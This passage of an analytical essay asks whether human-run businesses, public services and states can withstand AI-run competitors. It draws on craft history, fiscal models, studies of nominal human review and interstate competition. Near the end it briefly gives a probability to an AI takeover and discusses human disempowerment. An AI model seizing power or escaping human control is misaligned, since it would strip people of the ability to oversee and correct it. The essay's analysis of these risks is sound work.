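In-person services largely avoid the problem, since a customer can see who is cutting their hair. For other products, someone could inspect how the producer works, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs of the future. But inspection has a fixed cost, which small producers would find hardest to cover. If a certificate cost $5,000 a year, a firm that earned $5 above its other costs per hour of lessons would have to sell 1,000 hours a year to pay for it.

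An inspector can watch a potter work at the wheel, but would find it much harder to confirm that a mill's manager makes the decisions. A manager who approves four hundred AI-generated orders with little thought would probably pass a short inspection.

### Human labor without human decisions

Customers who like a handwritten note on their cup can see the barista, but not who sets the prices, chooses the suppliers or plans the shifts. A café chain could hand all of those decisions to AI, keep a barista at every counter and still collect the human premium. If delegation lowered its costs, the AI-run chain could undercut a human-run café with equally friendly baristas. The premium would help keep baristas employed, but it would not protect the human-run café. Imas acknowledges that a tailor or teacher in the relational sector may still be "selling relational labor to capital".

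Some buyers care whether a human makes the creative decisions as well as whether a human does the manual work. Granulo and colleagues found that people preferred a poster with a human designer even though a machine would print it. But none of these experiments tested whether buyers would pay more if people also set the prices or did the hiring.

The premium is more likely to protect human decision-making when the person customers value also runs the business, as with a therapist in private practice or a potter who owns the workshop. Even then, it mostly protects decisions about that business. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes Boston's West End in the late 1950s, a working-class district where people cared much more about relatives and friends than about their jobs. Residents had close relationships but few organizations and little trust in leaders, and they failed to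 stop the city from demolishing their neighborhood.

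## Which craft producers survived mass production, and why?

Craft producers have competed with much cheaper machine-made goods since the 1780s. A craft's "survival" can mean that people still practice it, that the original producers stayed in business, or that they kept their market share. Many crafts are still practiced even though most of the original producers closed and machine-made goods took most of the sales.

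### British handloom weavers

Spinning machines made handloom weaving a big industry before weaving machines destroyed it. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn created demand for weavers, and people could learn weaving quickly and do it at home. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe this history in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, using figures that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910. Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound).

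| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Cotton factory workers | Handloom weavers' weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 pence |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 pence |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

Weavers' pay collapsed long before their employment did. A week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, yet the number of weavers kept growing. Anyone who looked only at that number in 1831 would have thought the trade was stable.

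Acemoglu and Johnson connect the fall in hand weavers' pay with the spread of power looms. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, argues that the power loom was still too new to explain the weavers' early distress, and that their pay was already so low that manufacturers saw little to gain from buying machines. The older account seems right for much of the fall before 1820, when factories still employed only 11,000 weavers and too many people had entered hand weaving, which was an easy trade to take up.

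The hand weavers therefore survived for a while by accepting less money, as the human teams did in *Organizing Intelligence*. This stopped working as power looms improved. Power looms were hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the 1800s, but up to 7.5 times as fast by the mid-1820s. In 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms and 213,000 hand weavers in cotton. Hand weavers were about three-quarters of all cotton weavers, but if each power loom made 7.5 times as much cloth as a hand weaver, hand weavers made only about a fifth of the cloth.

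Customers did little to protect the weavers, since few would pay extra for plain cotton just because it was home-woven. Some weavers stayed because they valued setting their own hours, and many had no alternative. The Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers* reports that many relied on parish relief (local welfare payments) to top up their earnings even in the better years around 1820.

Handloom weaving lasted more than a century longer in silk than in cotton. Silk was a more distinctive product, but the market for handwoven silk was tiny. Stevengraph Silks' *The Last Handloom Weaver* describes a picture of Jim Clark, who wove patterned silk by hand at Paradise Mill in Macclesfield until the mill closed in 1981.

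### Districts of small firms

Small firms did better in some towns where many of them worked in the same trade. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's "Historical Alternatives to Mass Production" (1985) describes such industrial districts, including Lyon for silk and Sheffield and Solingen for cutlery. Firms there could switch quickly between products because they had general-purpose machines and skilled workers. They also subcontracted to each other and shared the cost of training, and local agreements discouraged them from competing by cutting wages.

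*The Second Industrial Divide* (1984), by Michael Piore and Charles Sabel, explains that mass production depends on specialized equipment, which pays for itself only if a factory makes many identical things. Suppose a press that stamps one pattern of knife costs $10,000 and saves $1 a knife. It is worth buying for a pattern that sells 50,000 knives but not for one that sells 500. A district that makes a hundred patterns in batches of 500 therefore faces little competition from factories that use such presses, even though it sells 50,000 knives in total. Piore and Sabel thought that mass production had become dominant partly through historical accident, and that small, flexible firms might become more competitive as demand became less uniform.

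According to *Strategies of economic adaptation*, a 2010 post on the blog Understanding Society, Sabel and Zeitlin argued in a 1997 book that alternatives to mass production lasted well into the twentieth century in a variety of industries.

Karel Williams and colleagues argued in "The End of Mass Production?" (1987) that real factories don't divide neatly into mass producers and flexible specialists, and that Piore and Sabel had shown little evidence that mass markets were breaking up. Bennett Harrison argued in *Lean and Mean* (1994) that large companies were also learning to be flexible, and were gaining control of some of the Italian districts that admirers held up as models.

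The historical cases show that small producers don't always disappear. They are weaker evidence of how often small producers last, because they include only successful districts, and they don't establish what share of industrial output those districts kept.

### Swiss mechanical watches

Swiss watchmakers faced competition from quartz watches, which were cheaper than mechanical watches and kept better time. A quartz watch uses a battery and a vibrating crystal, has fewer parts than a mechanical watch, and doesn't need a master craftsman to build it. The Swiss had a prototype in 1962, but Japanese companies were quicker to mass-produce quartz watches, and prices fell by a factor of 100 during the 1970s.

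Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, reports that Switzerland's share of world watch exports fell in about a decade from 55 to about 30 percent by value and from 45 to 10 percent by number. The paper also reports that around 60 percent of Swiss watch companies and two-thirds of the industry's jobs disappeared. The two largest groups, which together employed more than half of the workforce, were insolvent by the early 1980s, according to the business website Commoncog. Their brands, including Omega and Longines, survived because creditor banks brought in a consultant, Nicolas Hayek, to rescue them.

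The Swiss watch industry's recovery began in 1983, when Hayek's company launched the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch that cost 80 percent less to make than a typical mechanical one and sold as a fashion accessory. The industry used its new confidence and cash to reinvest in mechanical watches, which it now marketed as luxuries. By 2008 it again had 55 percent of world watch exports by value.

Switzerland regained that position with very few watches. In 2008 it exported 26.1 million of the about 1.2 billion watches made worldwide, and only 4.3 million of its exports were mechanical. The mechanical watches sold for an average of $2,612 each, compared with $2 for the average Chinese watch, and brought in over 70 percent of the Swiss industry's export revenue.

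Raffaelli attributes the revival to a change in what people thought a mechanical watch was for. In a sample of 700 Swiss watch advertisements, the share that mentioned the company's founding rose from 5 percent before 1983 to 28 percent after 1990, and claims of status also became more common. The advertisements show how companies sold their watches, but not how much this marketing contributed to the revival. The world also had many more rich people by 2008, and they might have bought expensive watches anyway. A later version of the study, *Technology Reemergence* (2018), uses the case to build a theory of how an old technology can find new growth, but a single success is not enough to test that theory.

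The law protects the watchmakers' location as part of the product. A watch can be labeled "Swiss Made" only if it has a Swiss movement, its final assembly and inspection take place in Switzerland, and at least 60 percent of its production costs are incurred there, according to an industry official interviewed in *"Swiss Made" remains a strong selling point internationally* on the Swiss government's portal for small businesses.

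The industry has since become even more exclusive. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* reports exports of 14.6 million watches worth 24.4 billion francs, up from 15.8 billion francs in 2008. Over that period, the number of watches exported fell by 44 percent and their average price rose from about 600 to about 1,700 francs.

### American craft brewing

The United States had thousands of breweries after the Civil War. Larger plants, better transport and Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, closed most of them, and by 1983 only 43 brewing firms remained. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) reports that the country had more than 1,400 breweries by mid-2000, and that almost all the new ones were small firms devoted to craftsmanship and taste. The leading brewer, Anheuser-Busch, was also growing during this time and had nearly 55 percent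 of domestic production by 2001.

Glenn Carroll and Anand Swaminathan explained the rise of microbreweries in "Why the Microbrewery Movement?" (2000) with Carroll's theory that large firms in the middle of a market leave its edges to specialists. Changes in the law also helped. Congress cut the beer tax for small brewers in 1976 and legalized home brewing in 1978, and many states later allowed pubs to brew their own beer.

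Swaminathan thought that customers also cared who made the beer. He says in UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* that an authentic identity with local consumers is a key ingredient of success, and he warns successful small brewers to be careful about expanding. A brewery that attracts customers by being small and local risks losing them as it grows, so their preference for small, local breweries protects it but also limits its market share.

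Figures from the Brewers Association, which represents small and independent brewers, show how tight that limit is. In 2025 the country's 9,578 craft breweries made up 98.5 percent of its breweries but sold only 13.4 percent of its beer. They took in 24.8 percent of the money, so a pint of craft beer sold for about twice as much as a pint of other beer, partly because craft breweries sell so much of it in their own bars.

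The number of craft breweries doubled between 2015 and 2024 but is now falling. New School Beer's *Major Revisions to the Brewers Association’s 2025 Industry Production Report* (2026) counts 300 openings and 481 closures in 2025. In June 2026 there were 9,344 breweries of all kinds, 1.8 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to New School Beer's *2026 Midyear Report on the State of the Craft Beer Industry* (2026). Americans are drinking less beer altogether, and craft beer's share rose slightly in 2025, so large brewers probably aren't the main cause of the decline.

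### Crafts, producers and market shares

The table compares the three cases that have usable figures.

| | Does the craft persist? | What happened to the original producers? | What share did the craft keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaving of cotton | Barely, with 3,000 weavers in 1862 | Their number fell 99 percent from 1831 to 1862 | From 66 percent of cotton workers in 1820 to under 1 percent in 1862 |
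| Swiss mechanical watches | Yes, with 4.3 million exported in 2008 | About 60 percent of Swiss watch companies disappeared | Under 0.5 percent of the world's watches in 2008, but nearly 40 percent of export value |
| Small-scale brewing in the US | Yes, with 9,578 craft breweries in 2025 | Nearly all closed before the revival | 13.4 percent of beer by volume and 24.8 percent by value in 2025 |

None of these crafts kept most of its market by quantity. Crafts outlast their market shares partly by definition, since a craft can't hold any share unless someone practices it, but the gap between survival and market share is very wide. Even the watchmakers, who did best, kept a large share only by value, by selling a few expensive watches to people who could already check the time on their phones.

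Famous cases probably make survival look more common than it was, because historians and business schools have more reason to study a craft that came back than one that disappeared.

A craft's recovery also did little for most of the people who had lost their living from it. A watchmaker who lost a job in 1978 would have been near retirement by the time luxury watches boomed, and the brewers of the 1980s were mostly newcomers. Similarly, if human-run firms become fashionable in thirty years, that may be too late to help the people who run them today.

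### Would AI leave the same openings?

Mass production was cheap because it was uniform, which protected small producers who made something different. AI weakens that protection wherever it makes variety cheap, as it did for the lesson company that copied the retired nurse's course. If a new knife pattern cost only $100 to set up, a mass producer would find even the district's batches of 500 worth taking. Industrial districts are therefore a poor guide to the prospects of human-run firms that depend on variety alone.

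Mechanical watches and craft beer are better precedents, because uniformity was not the main weakness of their mass-produced rivals. Swatch sold cheap quartz watches in a stream of new designs, and a giant brewer can make a good ale. People who buy a mechanical watch or a local beer are paying partly for how, where or by whom it was made, and an AI-run rival doesn't give them that by offering more variety. But like the café customers' taste for human baristas, these preferences don't protect humans' role in business decisions, since a watch can qualify as Swiss Made even if an AI system sets its price.

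Small local breweries also benefit because managing many locations is costly for a national chain. AI could lower that cost for a chain of brewery bars, as it could for a chain of cafés, but the chain would still have to pay for its buildings, equipment and bar staff.

The other big difference is that factories needed workers. Cotton factories employed five times as many people in 1862 as in 1806, so the industry employed more people after the hand weavers had gone than at their peak. This didn't save the weavers themselves from poverty, but it gave the next generation jobs. People also kept earning wages, so some could later afford craft goods. If AI-run producers needed few workers, human-run producers might lose sales both to these rivals and because fewer people had wages to spend.

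Needing workers also gave factory owners a reason to bargain with them. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers shared widely in the gains from machinery only after about 1850. By then, industry had created new jobs in repair, design and clerical work, and workers had begun to win voting rights and stronger unions. If an AI system could also do the new jobs, workers would have much less chance of sharing in the gains this way. Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that the direction of technology is a choice, and that developers could build AI mainly to give people better information for their own decisions. That would favor human-run producers, but a single mill or brewery can't make that choice for the whole industry.

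Factories still needed human managers, so people ran the winning companies in all these cases. When power looms displaced handlooms, control over the working day passed from weavers to mill owners, and when quartz watches displaced mechanical ones, sales passed from Swiss companies to Japanese ones. These cases are good evidence about whether weaker producers can survive, but in none of them did the stronger producers operate without human decisions.

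A revival also requires people who know how to do the work. Swiss mechanical watchmaking could recover partly because a third of the industry's jobs had survived the crisis, which left watchmakers to hire and to teach others. Brewing recovered with fewer skilled workers left, because home brewers could practice in their kitchens before they opened a business. Running a company is harder to practice as a hobby. If AI systems made nearly all business decisions for a generation, customers who came to prefer human-run firms might find few people able to run one.

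## Do public services and other sheltered sectors escape the pressure?

Much of what people do for one another takes place in sheltered sectors, where survival doesn't depend directly on winning customers from rivals. A court, for example, stays open even if a private arbitrator is cheaper, because the law gives it authority and taxes pay the judge. Public services, licensed professions, charities, religious bodies and households all have some of this shelter.

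Schools and public agencies are partly sheltered from competition because taxes fund them and their users often have nowhere else to go. Charities are supported by their donors, and churches by their members. Affection holds households together, so few parents would let an AI-run nursery raise their child just because it cost 10 percent less. Professional licenses give weaker protection because they keep out unlicensed rivals, including AI systems, but a licensed dentist can still lose patients to another dentist. Armies and foreign ministries compete with those of other countries.

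Sheltered organizations can survive even when they perform much worse than an available alternative. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of decisions about whom to release before trial. Following an algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants (mostly missed court dates) by up to 25 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent. A mill that lagged its rival by that much would lose every industrial bakery it supplied, but a court can keep operating because it can't go bankrupt.

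### Why human-run services get more expensive

Imas used Baumol's cost disease to argue that spending will shift toward human services. The same effect also explains how a school can become more expensive every year and still survive.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, of whom 80 make chairs and 20 teach. Each chair-maker produces 10 chairs a day and everyone earns the same, so a day of teaching costs as much as 10 chairs. A 20 percent tax pays the teachers. New machines then double each chair-maker's output and pay. The schools have to double teachers' pay too, or the teachers will leave to make chairs. A day of teaching now costs as much as 20 chairs, though each teacher still teaches the same number of children.

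The country can afford this. If it keeps 20 teachers, the tax stays at 20 percent and people have 1,600 chairs a day to buy instead of 800. If people want teaching to grow in step with chairs, a third of the workers will teach and the tax will rise to 33 percent, but people will have two-thirds more of both than before. Nothing forces the schools to close, even though they look less and less efficient next to the factory.

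The example works because the chair-makers keep their jobs and pay tax. If AI made the chairs without them, nothing would push up teachers' pay, but there would be far less wage income to tax.

### Money from the exposed economy

In the European Union, taxes take about 37 percent of labor income and 20 percent of capital income, so governments lose about 17 cents for each dollar that moves from wages to profits. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates what this would do to public budgets. The table shows how the deficit changes, in percentage points of the economy's total value added, if machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in private firms and tax rates stay the same.

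| Further tasks automated in public services | Services grow with demand | Services stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| 2.5 percent | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 5 percent | +0.92 | −1.78 |

In the middle row, the economy grows by at least 12 percent. When services grow with demand, cost disease causes only about a tenth of the rise in the deficit, and the shift from wages to profits causes the rest. Automating public services doesn't help in that column, because the extra growth raises demand for services while all the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. The deficit would stay level if services grew by 7.3 percent, but demand for them would grow by 11.3 percent.

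These scenarios are modest, and everyone in the model keeps a job. If labor's share of income fell from about 52 percent to 10 percent, the same tax rates on labor and capital would raise about 21 percent of value added instead of 29. Raising the tax on capital income from 20 to about 28 percent would make up the difference, so a government that could collect the tax could keep its human-run schools. Collecting it is harder when the owners live abroad. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreign investors supply the new capital, budgets worsen even when services don't grow.

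Charities and churches depend on the same wages. A church with 200 families who each give $500 a year receives $100,000. If 50 of those families lose their incomes and stop giving, it receives $75,000, even if they remain loyal to the church. Households are exposed too, since most live on wages.

### Comparison, habit and budgets

An AI arbitrator that can settle a dispute in a day won't force a court with a nine-month queue to close, but people with contract disputes may stop using the court, and voters may then see less reason to fund it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people perceive machine adjudication as less fair than human judging, which gives courts some protection. That perceived unfairness might matter less to someone who wants a $300 deposit back than to someone facing prison.

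AI also enters sheltered organizations without a decision by their leaders. In a study of Greek teachers, 48 percent used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Software suppliers also add AI to their products. When New York City restricted AI in its schools in September 2026, officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs that schools already used. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials had little hard data on how much schools were using AI.

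Governments that want to cut costs add to the pressure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which looks at policing, argues that general-purpose AI can save as much time as its sellers promise only if people check its work less. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report. AI can draft it in minutes, but a proper check takes seven hours, so the real saving is about three hours. If the budget assumes a saving of nine, the analyst has about an hour for the check.

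### School limits in New York and Los Angeles

Political pressure can also keep AI out of schools. The New York and Los Angeles school districts banned ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022, but within months both were moving toward accepting it. In March 2026 New York proposed rules that left most student use of AI to teachers' judgment. The backlash led the schools chancellor to admit that the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

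On September 2, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI from preschool through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) lists exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and some career courses. Up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots, including one for a reading tool limited to 15 minutes a week. Los Angeles also announced a one-year moratorium, which bars generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

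The districts could do this because a school system doesn't close when it gives up a useful tool. A private tutoring company that did the same would risk losing customers to rivals. But students can still get around the limits by using chatbots on their own devices, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*.

Limiting students' use of AI is also different from limiting what AI decides. New York's teachers may still plan lessons with AI. A separate rule forbids them to use it for grading or for deciding who graduates or moves up a year, according to a presentation described in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). Without that rule, a school could bar every student from using AI and still let AI decide who repeats third grade.

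### Shelter from competition and shelter from delegation

Institutions sheltered from competition can still delegate to AI, as in Sahoo's model of a single institution without rivals. A private monopoly might also delegate for convenience. Conversely, a law firm with many rivals may have to keep a human lawyer in charge of each case. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Free to delegate | Law requires a human decision |
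|---|---|---|
| **Rivals could close it** | Language-lesson firm | Law firm |
| **Rivals can't close it** | Household | Criminal court |

Governments have been slower than some private firms to adopt AI. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report on 200 government uses, attributes this to old computer systems, tight budgets, shortages of skills and data, and stricter privacy and transparency requirements. Many of the projects were still pilots. About 57 percent involved automation, according to AOC's *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, but automating a form or an answer to a routine question is not the same as delegating decisions to AI. Most of the obstacles, such as old computer systems, are temporary, while a legal requirement that a person make the decision lasts until lawmakers change it.

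Lawmakers can loosen legal limits on automation, as they have in the UK. UK law used to prohibit most wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Since February 5, 2026, it has generally allowed them, with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* notes that the old prohibition still applies to significant decisions that use especially sensitive personal data, such as health records.

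Some American states are instead building stronger rules for public-sector AI, including requirements for human review. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among them. Other laws restrict what officials can rely on. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, notes that the agencies it studied need evidence other than an algorithm's score before they investigate an allegation of maltreatment.

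Licensing rules reserve work for qualified people. New York's March guidance similarly required "qualified human decision-making" on school discipline, placement and graduation, according to BK Reader's *NYC sets limits on AI use for teachers*. But where license holders compete, such a rule may protect their jobs without ensuring that they exercise their own judgment. Suppose only a licensed surveyor may sign a house valuation. One surveyor spends three hours on each valuation and charges $300. Another approves an AI system's figure in ten minutes and charges $60. If both valuations are legal, a buyer who only needs the signature will choose the cheaper one.

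### Is human review real or nominal?

The law tries not to count empty approvals as human review. In the UK, a decision escapes the rules on automated decisions only if the human reviewer can change it and does more than rubber-stamp it, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The EU's AI Act formally goes further. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts the older EU data protection rule, which depends on whether a human took part in the decision, with the Act's requirement that oversight be effective. It also notes that there is no agreed measure of how effective the oversight must be.

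Studies of judges provide the best evidence that human review can be more than a formality. In the first randomized trial of a risk-scoring tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. *Man and machine* finds that judges often overrule such tools, and one study found that the tools' influence declined over time. These judges were clearly deciding for themselves, but their decisions did not become measurably more accurate, and in Virginia, departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

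The judges' independence may not last as AI improves. In one review, pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at distinguishing defendants who would get into trouble from those who wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Judges have good reason to doubt tools like these, but would find it harder to doubt a system that is nearly always right. Lawmakers may also begin to question the need for a judge to check such a system.

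Teachers were less independent in an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a list of which answers were right and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong by three points, as some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or an AI system and asked the teachers for their own grade.

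When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were still off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. After statistical adjustment, the remaining error was 22 percent larger with the AI label. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers had little at stake because their grades didn't affect real students. But they had the right answer in front of them, which a busy reviewer usually doesn't. Even so, they corrected only about half of the mistake when they thought a human had made it.

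Results from other workplaces are mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. It also cites a study of a real institution whose staff tended to override mistaken risk scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

Careful reviewers can fail for ordinary reasons. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps Dutch caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Officially, the caseworker has the final say. But if the tool reads an outdated record, a caseworker who believes that it simply applies the law may approve a wrongful refusal. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who reported finding invented legal authorities in an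 AI-generated draft and removing them, but the uncorrected draft still reached the appeal court.

All of this gets worse when reviewers have a lot to approve, as the mill manager did with four hundred orders. To counter such "approval fatigue", Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and giving them ways to keep up their own skills, both of which take up some of the time that AI was meant to save.

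Officials may catch more errors by reviewing fewer decisions. An official with eight hours to review 400 benefit decisions has 72 seconds for each. If 20 of the decisions are wrong and a review that short catches one error in twenty, the official will find about one. In the same time, the official could spend 12 minutes on each of 40 randomly chosen decisions, find about two errors and perhaps work out what caused them, so that the office could correct the others. But a law that requires a person to approve every decision would rule out this kind of sampling.

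## Is competition between states winner-take-all?

Schools and courts can survive despite being slower than an AI-run alternative because a state pays for them. But states also compete with each other. If a state is conquered because it kept people in charge of its army or economy, the institutions it funds are in danger too.

### War as natural selection

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. No higher authority protects states, so those that fail to match their rivals' methods suffer, and the others copy whatever works. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, for example, the other big powers of continental Europe copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers who plan for war.

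Charles Tilly used similar reasoning to explain how European states formed. Rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies to pay for wars, and rulers who couldn't raise enough money lost their land to those who could. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. *Beyond the Tilly Thesis* calls this kind of account "neo-Darwinian" because it treats natural selection on military capacity as the basic law of state formation. If that law still holds and delegating to AI makes armies stronger, states where people make the important decisions won't last.

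Europe's losses were slow, however. A fall from 500 units to 25 over 400 years is a loss of about 0.75 percent of the remaining units each year.

### Why territorial states won

*Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) examines three kinds of government that competed in Europe from about 1300, a competition that territorial states such as France had won by about 1650. The other two were city-states such as Venice and leagues of cities such as the Hansa, which linked 160 to 200 trading towns in northern Europe.

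States like France didn't start out stronger than city-states like Venice and Genoa. Around 1450, Venice and its mainland territories took in 60 percent more revenue than France. By some estimates, Genoa could raise 40,000 soldiers in 1295, while France's standing army in the mid-1400s had about 14,000.

Spruyt argues that territorial states won because they had a clear ruler and clear borders. French kings cut the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early 1300s, which made trade easier, whereas the Hansa's towns never agreed on a currency. A king could also sign a treaty for all his subjects. In the 1500s, English negotiators asked the Hansa for a list of its members. It refused, partly because it feared England would make separate deals with individual towns.

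The territorial states' success was only partly military. German princes copied these states' administration, and towns left the Hansa for the protection of territorial rulers. States also preferred to deal with governments like themselves. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognize the Hansa but accepted three of its towns, Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck, as participants in their own right. Although the towns were weaker than the league, other states knew whom they were dealing with.

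Something similar could happen with AI. Governments might distrust treaties that AI systems negotiated, which would favor human-run states. But if AI systems could prove that they would keep a promise, governments might prefer partners that let AI systems make binding commitments for them.

The losing forms of government also disappeared slowly. No single defeat ended the Hansa, and the last Italian city-states survived until Napoleon absorbed them, about five centuries after the competition began. AI could spread faster, because a government can install software much more quickly than a medieval prince could build a civil service.

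### How often states die

Waltz noticed that few states die, whereas many firms do. Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of when and why states die. Knowt's study notes on the article list 50 state deaths between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violent. States can die by conquest or long occupation, but also by joining a federation or breaking up.

Fazal found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Before then, the states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. A state's power was only weakly linked to its survival, so a modest loss of power from keeping people in charge should rarely destroy a state. A human-run state between two hostile neighbors would be at greater risk than an equally weak one elsewhere.

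Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts many more cases by including territories that govern themselves without diplomatic recognition. Gleditsch gives Somaliland as an example. Lemke also finds that a state's strength is unrelated to whether it dies, and that states that win conflicts don't tend to survive longer.

The book casts doubt on the usual explanation for the change after 1945, that countries came to regard conquest as illegitimate. One chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), finds that in the developing world, state death became less likely for unrecognized territories but not for sovereign states, which the norm is supposed to protect. The decline that Fazal found may therefore result in large part from conditions in richer countries, such as strong alliances.

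The survival of very small states counts against the selection view that states survive only by matching their rivals' strength. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and has survived without an army since 1868. Spruyt makes the same point about the tiny principalities that lasted in Germany and Italy until well into the nineteenth century.

Most of Germany's small states did disappear, though. Germany had around 300 territories in the late 1700s and 39 states after 1815. Liechtenstein shows that a state can survive without military strength when its neighbors have little to gain from conquering it or when other powers would object, but not that weak states can count on those conditions.

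### What protects weaker states

Mountains, seas, fortifications and allies make a state harder to conquer. Nuclear weapons let a weak state inflict terrible damage even if it would lose the war. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's influence.

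Differences in size also weaken selection between methods of government. The American economy is roughly sixty times as large as Denmark's. If human control made American forces 20 percent less effective, the United States would still be far stronger than Denmark, however well Denmark used AI. The better method wins reliably only when the competitors are otherwise similar, like the two lesson firms.

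Norms work by making conquest damaging to the conqueror even when it would succeed. In *State Death*, Fazal credits the United States with enforcing the norm against conquest, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. *The Return of Conquest?* describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the most threatening test of the norm since the Second World War.

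Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on data about 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but states still seize small pieces of territory despite the norm against conquest (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). A state can therefore lose a contest over an island or a border district and still survive.

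### Assadi's three conditions

Even if competition eliminates few states, it could still determine how the survivors live. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Farmers got more food from each acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease, but people who preferred to keep hunting had to move, die or take up farming.

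Assadi finds it difficult to see how the world could avoid such a future without at least one of three conditions.

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing by agreement. In the 1970s fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licenses, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day. They enforced the rules themselves.
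- A strong defensive advantage would let each society ignore its competitors. The sea once did this for hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, whom farmers had no ships to reach.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

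If these probabilities are 80, 70 and 50 percent, their product is 28 percent. This is a lower bound, since a world government might exist and still not stop the competition. If there is also a 10 percent chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound falls to about 25 percent.

Assadi concludes that people need to be very confident that at least one condition will hold before they dismiss an evolutionary future, though they don't have to be very confident about any particular one. Someone who gives each condition a 79 percent chance of holding, even if the earlier ones have failed, gets an upper bound of just under 1 percent on the chance of such a future. That is a demanding assumption, because the conditions could easily fail together. If governments distrust each other too much to form a world government, they will probably find it hard to coordinate in other ways.

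The calculation also assumes that unrestrained competition is strong enough to set the world's direction. If there is only a 50 percent chance of that, the 28 percent falls to 14 percent. Assadi acknowledges that many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more than fossil fuels. One explanation is that technology has changed too fast for selection to eliminate these practices, since a handicap today may not matter after the next big invention. If so, human-run states might be safer while AI is changing quickly than after its progress slows and the best way to use it becomes clear.

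An evolutionary future and human disempowerment could each happen without the other. Competition could produce a world of human-run states that nobody likes, and people could choose to hand their decisions to AI without any competitive pressure to do so.

### Can AI do the competing for us?

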